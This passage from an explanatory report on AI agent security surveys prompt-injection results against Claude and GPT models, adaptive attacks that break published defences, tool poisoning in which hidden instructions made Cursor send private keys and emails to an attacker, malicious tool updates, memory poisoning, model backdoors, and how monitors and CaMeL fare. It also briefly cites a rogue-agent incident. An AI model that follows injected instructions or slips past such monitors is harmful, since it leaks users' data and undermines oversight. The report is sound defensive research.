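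CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so that an attack could not score well merely by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated bank, travel agency and chat workspace, although they were not written for those settings. The model and the 81 per cent figure are long out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust a low success rate measured with a fixed list of old attacks.

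Defences can also fail when attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method for each defence that could adapt to it. In the automated methods, a program proposes attacks, measures how well each one works, and uses the results to produce better ones. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

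Two of the defences only add to the text that the model reads. Spotlighting marks some of the text with special symbols and tells the model which parts to attend to, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks was as low as 1 per cent, but attacks found by an automated search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. In one successful attack, the injected text claimed that an access policy required a "one-time credential validation" and listed the harmful steps as part of it. Repeating the user's request did not help, because the injected text presented these steps as the way to fulfil that request.

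Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and, for some methods, full access to the model's inner workings. They tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. They are better evidence of how reliable the original papers' tests were, since those tests used attacks that did not adapt to the defence. Human participants also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching, so the failures did not depend on automated search.

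### What repeated attempts add up to

Attackers rarely have to stop after one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single attempt fails, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n fail. With p at 0.5 per cent, the competition rate for Claude Opus 4.5, the chance of at least one success is about 39 per cent after 100 attempts, passes 50 per cent at the 139th, and reaches about 92 per cent after 500.

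Real results do not follow this curve closely. A Gray Swan benchmark tested Opus 4.5 with attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts. CAISI repeated five of its hijacking tasks 25 times each. VentureBeat reported similar figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a screen. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

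| Test | One attempt | After repeated attempts | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| The same | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average of five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The formula overestimates how often attackers succeed because it assumes the same p everywhere. In the 2026 competition, nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, so the successful attacks behind its 0.5 per cent average all came from the other 13. Suppose attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but after 500 attempts in each scenario the attacker will have succeeded in only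 about half of them, not the 92 per cent that the formula predicts. Repeating the same message also adds less than trying a new one, since whatever made the model ignore it the first time will probably make the model ignore it again.

Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. Someone who sees why one attempt failed can write a better one, and someone who finds an attack that works can send it to thousands of people. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, the attacks worked on the same model again at least half the time. The 0.5 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to later targets of an attack that has already worked.

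The comparison also shows how much the reported success rate depends on the attacker. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts in the open competition and in 4.7 per cent of single attempts when the attacks were chosen for their strength.

### Results for newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in both competitions. Information on their successors comes mainly from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of new models. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic.

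The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives separate results for the model with and without additional safeguards. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without the safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The rate without safeguards had been 50.7 per cent for the earlier Sonnet 4.6, so the model itself had also improved. But most of the protection came from the safeguards, so a company that runs the same model in its own harness without them should not expect a rate of 0.5 per cent. With the safeguards on, switching off extended reasoning lowered the rate to zero, whereas reasoning had seemed to help Kimi K2 resist attacks.

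The setting matters just as much. All 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted programming environment failed, but attacks on the same model often succeeded when it operated a screen. A firm therefore has to know which of these settings its own agent resembles before it can interpret a "0 per cent" in a system card.

The same caution applies to Claude Opus 5's perfect browser score from July 2026. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's claim of near-immunity concerns Anthropic's own software, which leaves open how the model performs in other companies' products. For Claude Opus 5.5, from September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) simply calls the new model more resistant. The card also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious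 instructions, and that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can get better at resisting commands from strangers while getting worse at refusing a user's bad requests.

The cheaper models matter because companies use them for quick, repetitive work, where an agent may read a lot of outside text. Anthropic's small model was the least robust of its models in the 2026 competition. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, is more robust.

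OpenAI's published tests have been narrower. VentureBeat found that the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks that OpenAI already knew and that came through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Given the experiments by CAISI and by Nasr and colleagues, a good score on known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks typed into the chat and higher rates against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Participants in the 2025 competition found the same difference.

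Anthropic's more detailed reporting makes its models look worse in some ways than those of a developer that publishes a single favourable score. The competitions are a useful check on this because they tested several companies' models on the same scenarios. The Claude and GPT families both had notably lower attack success rates than most others in these competitions.

### Attacks in real use

None of these competitions, experiments or system cards measures how often criminals attack agents in ordinary use, or how often those attacks succeed. Dziemian and colleagues say that their rates are not real-world frequencies. Demonstrations against real products, such as those on Willison's list, don't show how common attacks are either.

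Estimating the real-world success rate would require knowing how many of the emails, pages and files that agents read contain an attack, and how many of those attacks the agents follow. Both numbers are hard to get. The second is especially hard because attacks can be concealed, and users can't report what they don't notice. Incident reports will therefore tend to miss the best-concealed successful attacks.

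The share of inputs that contain attacks can matter more than any difference between models. Suppose a firm's agents read 10,000 emails a day and each attack has a 0.5 per cent chance of success. The firm can expect a successful attack about every 200 days if one email in 10,000 contains an attack, but one every two days if one in 100 does.

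## Which weaknesses lie outside the model?

An agent can be insecure even if its model resists every injection. The office assistant also depends on its credentials, the programs behind its tools, its stored notes and the software packages its developer installed. An attacker can target any of these, and in some of the cases below the model does exactly what its user asked and its input contains nothing suspicious.

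### Permissions and credentials

The mail service accepts requests from anyone who presents the assistant's credential and cannot distinguish between the harness, a faulty tool and a thief with a copy. The damage a thief can do therefore depends on what the credential permits and how long it keeps working.

Agents often keep credentials where all their tools can read them. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool usually cannot see the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the model passes them on. But a tool that runs on the user's computer inherits the agent's access to files, which often include a settings file with passwords and keys. A calculator installed next to Maria's mail tool could read her mail credential, even though it doesn't need it.

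Many credentials also last a long time. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 per cent of 7,973 servers relied on static tokens or keys. These typically work until someone replaces them, so a thief may still be able to use one weeks later. If several agents share a key, the logs do not show which agent used it, and the firm cannot cancel it for one without cutting off the others.

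### Misleading tool descriptions

Whoever writes an MCP tool also writes its description, which the harness adds to the model's input. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in these descriptions.

The company, which sells security software for agents, built a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read certain private files and include their contents in the tool call. The programming agent Cursor followed these instructions and sent the tool the user's configuration file and a private key for logging in to other computers. Cursor had asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a simplified summary that left out the key.

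In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server that offered another tool for adding numbers. This tool's description claimed that all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. The model didn't need to call the adding tool. A tool that Maria never uses could redirect her mail in the same way, as long as its description is in the model's input.

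These were demonstrations on one product. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoned descriptions in seven harnesses, all running GLM-5.3-Flash. When the attacker's instructions arrived in an update to the description, the attacks achieved their exact goal in 20.2 per cent of tasks on average. That figure excludes attacks that did damage without achieving their exact goal. When the goal was to replace a research note with a particular text, for example, the agent overwrote the note in 42.4 per cent of tasks but used the attacker's text in only 14.4 per cent.

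How often the model made the extra tool call depended heavily on the harness. It made the call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code but never in OpenCode. Kan and colleagues suggest that each harness's own instructions affect whether the model treats the added text as part of the normal procedure.

### Tools that change after approval

A user who approves a tool trusts the version that exists at that moment. Invariant Labs warned that a server could change a tool's description after approval. Kan and colleagues studied changes to the tool's code and call the resulting weakness the tool update gap.

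In one attack, the first version of a tool works as described and the user approves it. An update then keeps the same name, description and normal output, but adds code that does something else whenever the tool runs. The harness applies the old permission to the new code. Some harnesses require the user to confirm each call, but confirmation authorises the call without checking what the code now does. Making the model more resistant to prompt injection would not help, because the model calls the tool for a legitimate reason and gets the correct output.

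Kan and colleagues tested three harmful actions in an update to a text-tidying tool: sending away a file of fake credentials, placing an order through a test service, and altering a research note. The attack succeeded every time in all seven harnesses, and the user received correctly tidied text in 99.6 per cent of tasks. The success rate averaged 97.6 per cent across all the experiments, including those with other models and tools. Some attacks failed because the model passed badly formatted data to a spreadsheet tool, which stopped before doing either its legitimate work or the harm.

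Success rates this high are unsurprising, because code that has permission to run will normally run. The more important finding is that old permissions carried over to new code in all seven harnesses. Kan and colleagues wrote the tools themselves and assumed that the attacker already controlled updates to an installed tool. They did not measure how often this happens, but they cite a precedent from ordinary software, the XZ Utils incident, in which a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor to a widely used Linux compression library.

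Reviewing each update helps only if the reviewer can understand the code. A language model reviewing the updates rejected 98.3 per cent of the malicious ones when the code was readable. After Kan and colleagues disguised the code, the attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time despite the review.

### Tools built to do harm

Some tools are malicious from the start. Hu and colleagues explain that such a tool does harm only if a user installs it, the model selects it for a task, and its code contains the harmful behaviour. A malicious tool doesn't need to exploit a flaw to get past a computer's defences, as traditional malware often does, because agents are designed to run tools.

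Hu and colleagues listed 13 harmful behaviours, including stealing an agent's stored notes, deleting or encrypting its files, and using up the computer's processing power. They then had language models write 100 tools for each behaviour, while a separate program checked that every tool worked and differed from the earlier ones. The models' safety training did not stop them from writing the tools, and each tool cost an average of 1.3 to 3.3 US cents, depending on the model. The researchers also inserted harmful functions into 5,727 real tools from public directories.

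Existing detectors, including VirusTotal (a commercial malware-scanning service) and three scanners designed for agent tools, missed many malicious tools in this collection and flagged many harmless ones. The study shows that malicious tools are cheap to make and hard to screen out, but it does not show how many are already in circulation. Checking by hand is hardly practical for the largest directories, one of which listed more than 934,000 tools within months of its launch.

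### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

An agent's developer also trusts the packages the agent is built from and the packages those depend on. LiteLLM is a popular Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole credentials.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give the company's account of how this happened.

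1. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes the software, ran a security scanner called Trivy. It did not insist on a known version of Trivy, and at some point it fetched a compromised one.
2. All the steps of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read the credentials for publishing new releases. These were static and long-lived.
3. The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages.

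LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that malicious versions of LiteLLM searched the computers they were installed on for cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys, then sent what they found to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. Some victims might never have chosen to install LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it automatically as a component.

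PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version. The malicious versions did not affect users of the company's official Docker image, a ready-made package with fixed component versions.

The two accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure seems more likely. PyPI put the normal rate at about 1,700 installations a minute, which would give only about 68,000 installations across all versions in 40 minutes.

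The number of downloads may overstate the number of victims, because one organisation's automated systems can download a package many times. Neither account gives the number of credentials the attackers obtained. But the incident shows that attackers can reach the builders and users of AI software without tricking a model.

### Poisoned data, backdoors and unsafe model files

Models have their own supply chain. A developer who downloads a model trusts the people who trained it, the sources of its training data and the site that hosts the file.

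Data poisoning means adding material to the training data to change what a model learns. Developers of large models collect more text from the public web than anyone could read, so an outsider may be able to add to it. The effect may be general, such as a bias or more mistakes, or it may be a backdoor. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) describes backdoors as hidden triggers, introduced during training, that take effect only when a specific input appears. According to the paper, a backdoor in an agent could cause unauthorised calls to other applications or falsify logs.

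A backdoor is hard to find because the model behaves normally unless the input contains the backdoor's trigger, which a tester is unlikely to come across by chance. The harness cannot remove the backdoor because it lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces research on poisoning in machine learning back to the early 2010s, long before language-model agents existed. There is much less work on backdoors in agents, and Hossain and colleagues cite only five papers on them in their classification.

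The file that contains a model can also be dangerous, because some formats can hold program code as well as weights. Pickle, a Python format that developers have often used to save models, can run commands as soon as a program opens the file. Someone who opens a downloaded model just to inspect it may therefore run an attacker's code before running the model. Formats that store only the weights and a description of their layout prevent this, but they don't protect against backdoors, which are in the weights themselves.

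### Corrupted memory

The harness treats an agent's stored notes as useful information from earlier work, so an attacker who gets an instruction into them can influence later sessions too. If Maria's assistant saved a line from a hostile email as one of her preferences, the note would remain after she deleted the email.

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how an instruction stored in an agent's memory affects its later choice of tools. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two common toolkits for building agents. They had the agent store an instruction to use a risky tool instead of a safe equivalent, then cleared the conversation and gave it an ordinary task, so that only the stored instruction could affect its choice. The agent chose the risky tool in 97 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the model and toolkit, but never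 when its memory was empty or held only harmless notes.

Stored instructions to change the order of steps, such as making a payment before the check that should come first, were less effective, at 53 to 69 per cent. The preference for the risky tool lasted through more than 30 rounds of interaction and remained after explicit corrections, which left the original note in place.

These rates apply to an agent that has already stored the instruction. Xu and colleagues put it there by talking to the agent, as a user would. A stranger who can only send Maria an email would first need a prompt injection to make the assistant save the text, and that may fail. The trials counted how often the agent chose the wrong tool and did not measure whether anyone was harmed.

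### Servers without authentication

A server with no authentication accepts requests from anyone who can connect to it. An attacker who finds one can call its tools directly, without manipulating an agent.

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. Later versions added rules for OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. Of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found on the public internet, 40.55 per cent offered their tools without authentication. Most of those they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

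Servers that require a login can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Some could let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample may overstate the problem, because the researchers could not test the 316 servers with strict corporate access controls.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and a flaw that lets an outsider use the server to send requests to internal systems, another case of a confused deputy. Padilla also reports that 91.8 per cent of the servers lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so this figure is not the share that was open to anyone.

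Of the servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6 per cent were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. It could also mean that many were short-lived experiments, which would fit what Zhou and colleagues saw in their sample.

### Errors that spread between agents

An agent that receives work from another agent tends to accept it as correct. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an agent that takes the wrong customer number from a conversation and passes it on. The next agent looks up that customer's account without noticing the error, and later agents build on the result. If each of five agents is right 98 per cent of the time and none catches another's mistake, the whole chain is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵).

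An attacker can exploit trust between agents. An agent with few permissions may read a hostile web page and send the page's instructions to an agent with more permissions to carry out. Hossain and colleagues note that messages between agents usually lack cryptographic proof of who sent them, so one agent can pose as another by claiming its role. Human approval may not stop this, because each approval screen may show only one agent's part of the work.

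The evidence for these risks is mostly theoretical. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to propose about 1,700 possible threats, which they organised into 193 after an expert review. The list is a useful checklist but doesn't record actual incidents. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attack could spread through a self-forwarding email, but only in a mock system. *LLM agents security duality* describes research on multi-agent systems as largely exploratory.

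### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP, the software security non-profit, published a list of ten main risks for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives an example for most of them. The table compares the list with the weaknesses described so far.

| OWASP entry | Corresponding weakness | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|
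| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Prompt injection | EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an assistant leak data |
| ASI02, Tool Misuse | Excessive permissions, which let an agent do damage with legitimate tools | Amazon Q, a programming assistant |
| ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | Shared or long-lived credentials; servers without authentication | None named |
| ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Misleading descriptions, changed tools, malicious tools, compromised packages, poisoned training data and backdoors | An attack through GitHub's MCP server |
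| ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution | Model files that run code; some server flaws | AutoGPT, an early agent |
| ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted memory | An attack on Gemini's memory |
| ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Messages without proof of the sender | None named |
| ASI08, Cascading Failures | Errors that spread between agents | None named |
| ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Approval requests that hide what matters, as in Cursor's dialog | None named |
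| ASI10, Rogue Agents | None of the above, since the fault is in the agent's own behaviour | An incident at Replit, a programming platform |

Some of the list's categories match the weaknesses only loosely. ASI04 covers half a dozen weaknesses that call for different precautions, while servers without authentication have no entry of their own. The list reflects the judgement of hundreds of contributors and reviewers. The announcement contains no information on how often each problem occurs, so the numbering doesn't show which problems are most frequent.

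Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security frameworks against their own list of 193 threats and gave OWASP's work on agents the highest overall score, 65.3 per cent. This is probably a percentage of the maximum score, not the percentage of threats covered, since they also state that no framework covers most of the threats in any category.

### What researchers have studied

Hossain and colleagues searched six databases for research on the security of language-model agents from 2023 to 2025. They screened 743 records and kept 85 papers. Of these, 47 were mainly about attacks and 12 about defences, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. The review later counts 17 defence papers, because it includes five that reduce the harm from attacks without detecting them. On that count, attack papers would still outnumber defence papers by about 2.8 to 1.

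The review also sorts papers by the part of the agent they concern, and a paper can count more than once. It found that 66 per cent dealt with what the model takes in, such as prompt injections, and only 4.7 per cent (four papers) with the actions an agent takes. The second figure may be too low, because the review's classification cites nine different papers under misused tools, injected code and sandbox escapes, which would be about 11 per cent.

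Hossain and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to convenience. A researcher needs only access to a model to test a prompt injection, but must build a working agent with realistic tools to study harmful actions. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of which weaknesses are most dangerous. They are also somewhat out of date, because the review stops at the end of 2025 and the studies of malicious tools, tool updates and exposed servers described above all appeared in 2026.

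### New faults or familiar ones?

Hossain and colleagues conclude that agents are insecure because their parts are closely connected and poorly isolated, which lets a fault in one part spread to the others. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, for example, the malicious server had no access to the email server, but both supplied text to the same model, and the malicious server could control the email server through it. Corruption spreads in a similar way through memory, where something the agent read once can affect which tools it chooses weeks later.

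However, the paper is a literature review, so it can only infer this cause from other people's results. A direct test would vary how well an agent's parts are isolated and measure how far the same fault spreads. Weak isolation also occurs outside agents. LiteLLM's scanner could read the release credentials because all the build steps shared one environment, and no model was involved.

This supports an opposing view, that these are ordinary software faults with known fixes. Programmers have known how to prevent SQL injection for decades, and pinning package versions and using short-lived credentials would have blocked parts of the LiteLLM attack. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that such ordinary flaws and tool poisoning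 both arise because nobody properly checks the data passing through the tools.

Collections of known vulnerabilities are likely to favour this view. The first of these studies took many of its cases from a public database of software flaws, which is better suited to recording a bug in a particular program than a model's general tendency to treat what it reads as true. Padilla argues that poisoned descriptions have no direct equivalent in web security.

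Familiar security fixes work best when the danger lies in code, credentials or network access. A program can check whether a file has changed since a user approved it, or whether a caller has a valid key. It is much harder to check whether a tool description or a stored note will mislead a model, since both are ordinary language that the agent sometimes has to follow. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* identifies a common root cause, but that does not provide a common fix for these language-based weaknesses.

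## Which defences limit the damage?

Some defences make it less likely that a stranger's email takes control of Maria's assistant, while others limit what the assistant can do if that happens. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, similarly distinguishes probabilistic controls, such as a program that recognises most attacks, from deterministic ones, such as a network rule that holds whatever the model does. The brief advises against relying on detection alone.

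### Training, filters and monitoring models

Developers can train the model to ignore commands in outside text, and successful attacks on recent models have become much rarer. They can also add an input filter, usually a small model that reads each email or web page first and flags anything that looks like an attack. A monitoring model checks whether the tool calls that the main model proposes fit the user's request. In Maria's case, a filter might detect the hidden passage in the hotel newsletter, and a monitor might flag the search for contracts as unrelated to step-free access.

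Anthropic made a monitoring model the default in Claude Code in August 2026, replacing most requests for the user's approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 indirect injections ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0 per cent of the time without a monitor and 5.8 per cent of the time with OpenAI's own monitor. With Anthropic's monitor, the average rate for three Claude models fell from 0.09 per cent to zero. But 0.09 per cent is only about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the test can't show how much protection Anthropic's monitor added.

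Monitors seem to work better when they have more context. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work, and Anthropic's monitor missed 12 per cent of the attacks. That fell to 7 per cent after Anthropic gave the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository was public.

All these methods can fail against attackers who adapt to them, as Nasr and colleagues showed for 12 published defences. They can also fail when an attack contains no command to detect. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The attacker plants false data, such as an email sender's name, that the model mistakes for trusted data. The agent still does what its user asked, but with the attacker's data. For example, Maria's assistant might send a file meant for Dana to a stranger's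 address.

Against an agent running GPT-5.2, ordinary injections succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, while attacks that used planted data succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time. Llama Prompt Guard 2, an input filter from Meta, flagged 326 of 935 ordinary injections and none of the 108 planted-data attacks. A monitor that compared the agent's actions with the request flagged only 14 of the 108, and gave the right reason for one. A person reading the other 13 warnings would have looked in the wrong place for the problem.

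Filters and monitors are still worth having because they need little setup for each new task and can catch harms that no permission rule describes, such as a misleading summary. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that detection methods are heuristic and cannot guarantee that an attack will fail.

### What a second layer adds

Suppose the model in Maria's assistant obeys 0.5 per cent of attacks, and a filter in front of it misses 10 per cent. An attack has to get past both, so it is tempting to multiply the two rates:

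0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent

Even then, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one success. The multiplication is also correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that the filter is no more likely to miss attacks that work on the model than any others. The correct second factor is the share of attacks that the filter misses *among those that work on the model*. The table shows how much the result changes with that share.

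| Share of the model's failures that the filter also misses | Attacks that get past both | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 0.05% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 22% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 39% |

In the last row, the filter adds nothing, although it catches nine attacks in ten. Choi and colleagues found close to the same result for planted data, where attacks succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time without the filter and 50.0 per cent with it. Both layers are likely to fail on the same attacks when developers train them on the same known attacks. A deployer should therefore test a filter on the attacks that its own model obeys. Natanzi and Tang complain more generally that separate defences rarely combine well.

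By contrast, if a permission limit in the harness blocks all messages to addresses outside Maria's company, an attacker cannot email the contracts to an outside address, no matter how many times they try or how well they write. This assumes only that the harness checks addresses correctly.

### Narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and sandboxes

The limit on outside mail stops only one harm. A hijacked assistant could still delete messages, give Dana a wrong answer, or leak the contracts by opening a web address that contains their text. Preventing that leak takes a separate limit, such as the systems the Frontier Model Forum describes, which stop an agent from automatically opening any address that isn't already in a public index. The hotel's page is probably in such an index, but an address that an attacker has just made up to carry stolen text won't be.

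A sandbox can limit an agent's access to files and the network, but its rules may be too coarse. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, a prompt injection can still leak data in a plausible email. Allowing mail only to approved recipients would be a narrower rule.

Short-lived credentials protect mainly against theft. If the assistant's access to the mailbox expires after ten minutes, a thief who copies the credential has little time to use it. An injection that arrives during those ten minutes can still use the access, so the credential should also grant as few permissions as possible. The Forum's brief suggests granting each permission only when a task needs it and withdrawing it straight afterwards. It notes that this is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

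These limits have to be in software that the model can't change. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built on this principle, in which the model only proposes actions and the host application authorises them. The paper reports no measurements of how well the harness works.

Strict limits make an agent less useful. If Maria's assistant cannot write to anyone outside the company, it cannot ask the hotel about the lift. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Another option is to give each task its own limits. Maria's assistant could then write to the hotel when she asks it to, but not while it summarises her inbox.

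A language model can write those limits. In Progent, a model writes permission rules from the user's request and revises them as tool results arrive. Choi and colleagues found that Progent cut the success rate of planted-data attacks from 49.1 to 22.2 per cent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 86.5 to 81.4 per cent. But because the model reads tool results when it revises the rules, an attacker can cause it to loosen them. *Trident* (2026) tested Progent with all its revisions approved, on tasks in which the agent had to read hostile content to know what to do. Attacks succeeded in 7 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

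### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, settles the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent into two models. A privileged model plans the actions and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that this split alone does not stop an attacker from changing the data passed to a correctly chosen tool call. CaMeL therefore also labels data and checks the labels.

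It would handle Maria's request roughly as follows.

1. The privileged model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which finds Dana's message, extracts the hotel's name, searches the web for its access details, extracts the answer and sends it to Dana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages about the June meeting, including the stranger's newsletter, and stores them without showing them to the privileged model.
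3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns the name of a hotel. The newsletter may mislead it into returning the wrong name, but cannot make it search for contracts, because it has no tools and the program contains no such step.
4. The interpreter gives each value two labels. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "readers" records who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small function that someone wrote in advance. The policy examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call. For the final email, it might require that Dana's address came from Maria's own address book and that Dana is allowed to read everything in the message.

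The labels matter when an attacker's text could end up in a sensitive place. Suppose Maria had asked the assistant to reply to the address given in a message. The plan would be correct, but an attacker might have supplied the address. The "sources" label would show that the address came from an email, and the policy could deny the call.

CaMeL doesn't check whether information is true, so the hotel's page, or an attacker's, can still make the assistant tell Dana about a lift that does not exist. If Maria's request contains a condition, such as "if it has no lift, cancel the booking", an attacker can also influence which branch the program takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a way to judge designs that fix the plan in advance. It compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and checks but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted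 text. Any difference in behaviour is then the effect of the injection.

### CaMeL's security and its cost in completed tasks

Several groups have tested CaMeL since its release. In the table, the figures for completed tasks come from runs without attacks.

| Test and model | Attack success without and with CaMeL | Tasks completed without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| *Trident*, AgentDojo's injections, GPT-4.1 | 34.1% and 0% | 82.5% and 42.3% |
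| *Trident*, AgentDojo's injections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% and 0% | 86.6% and 46.4% |
| Choi and colleagues, planted data, GPT-5.2, strictest version of CaMeL | 49.1% and 0% | 86.5% and 36.5% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in these tests, but agents using it completed at most about half as many tasks as they did without it. It did not measurably improve security with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model already resisted all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The results for planted data suggest that CaMeL helps more against attacks the model has not learned to resist.

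This protection requires label checks, and even in a sound design they must be implemented correctly. When Choi and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies, attacks using planted data succeeded 25.0 per cent of the time, because the data misled the quarantined model into returning false values. The normal version, with policies, did hardly better, at 23.1 per cent. Its software lost the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value, which Choi and colleagues reported to the developers as a bug.

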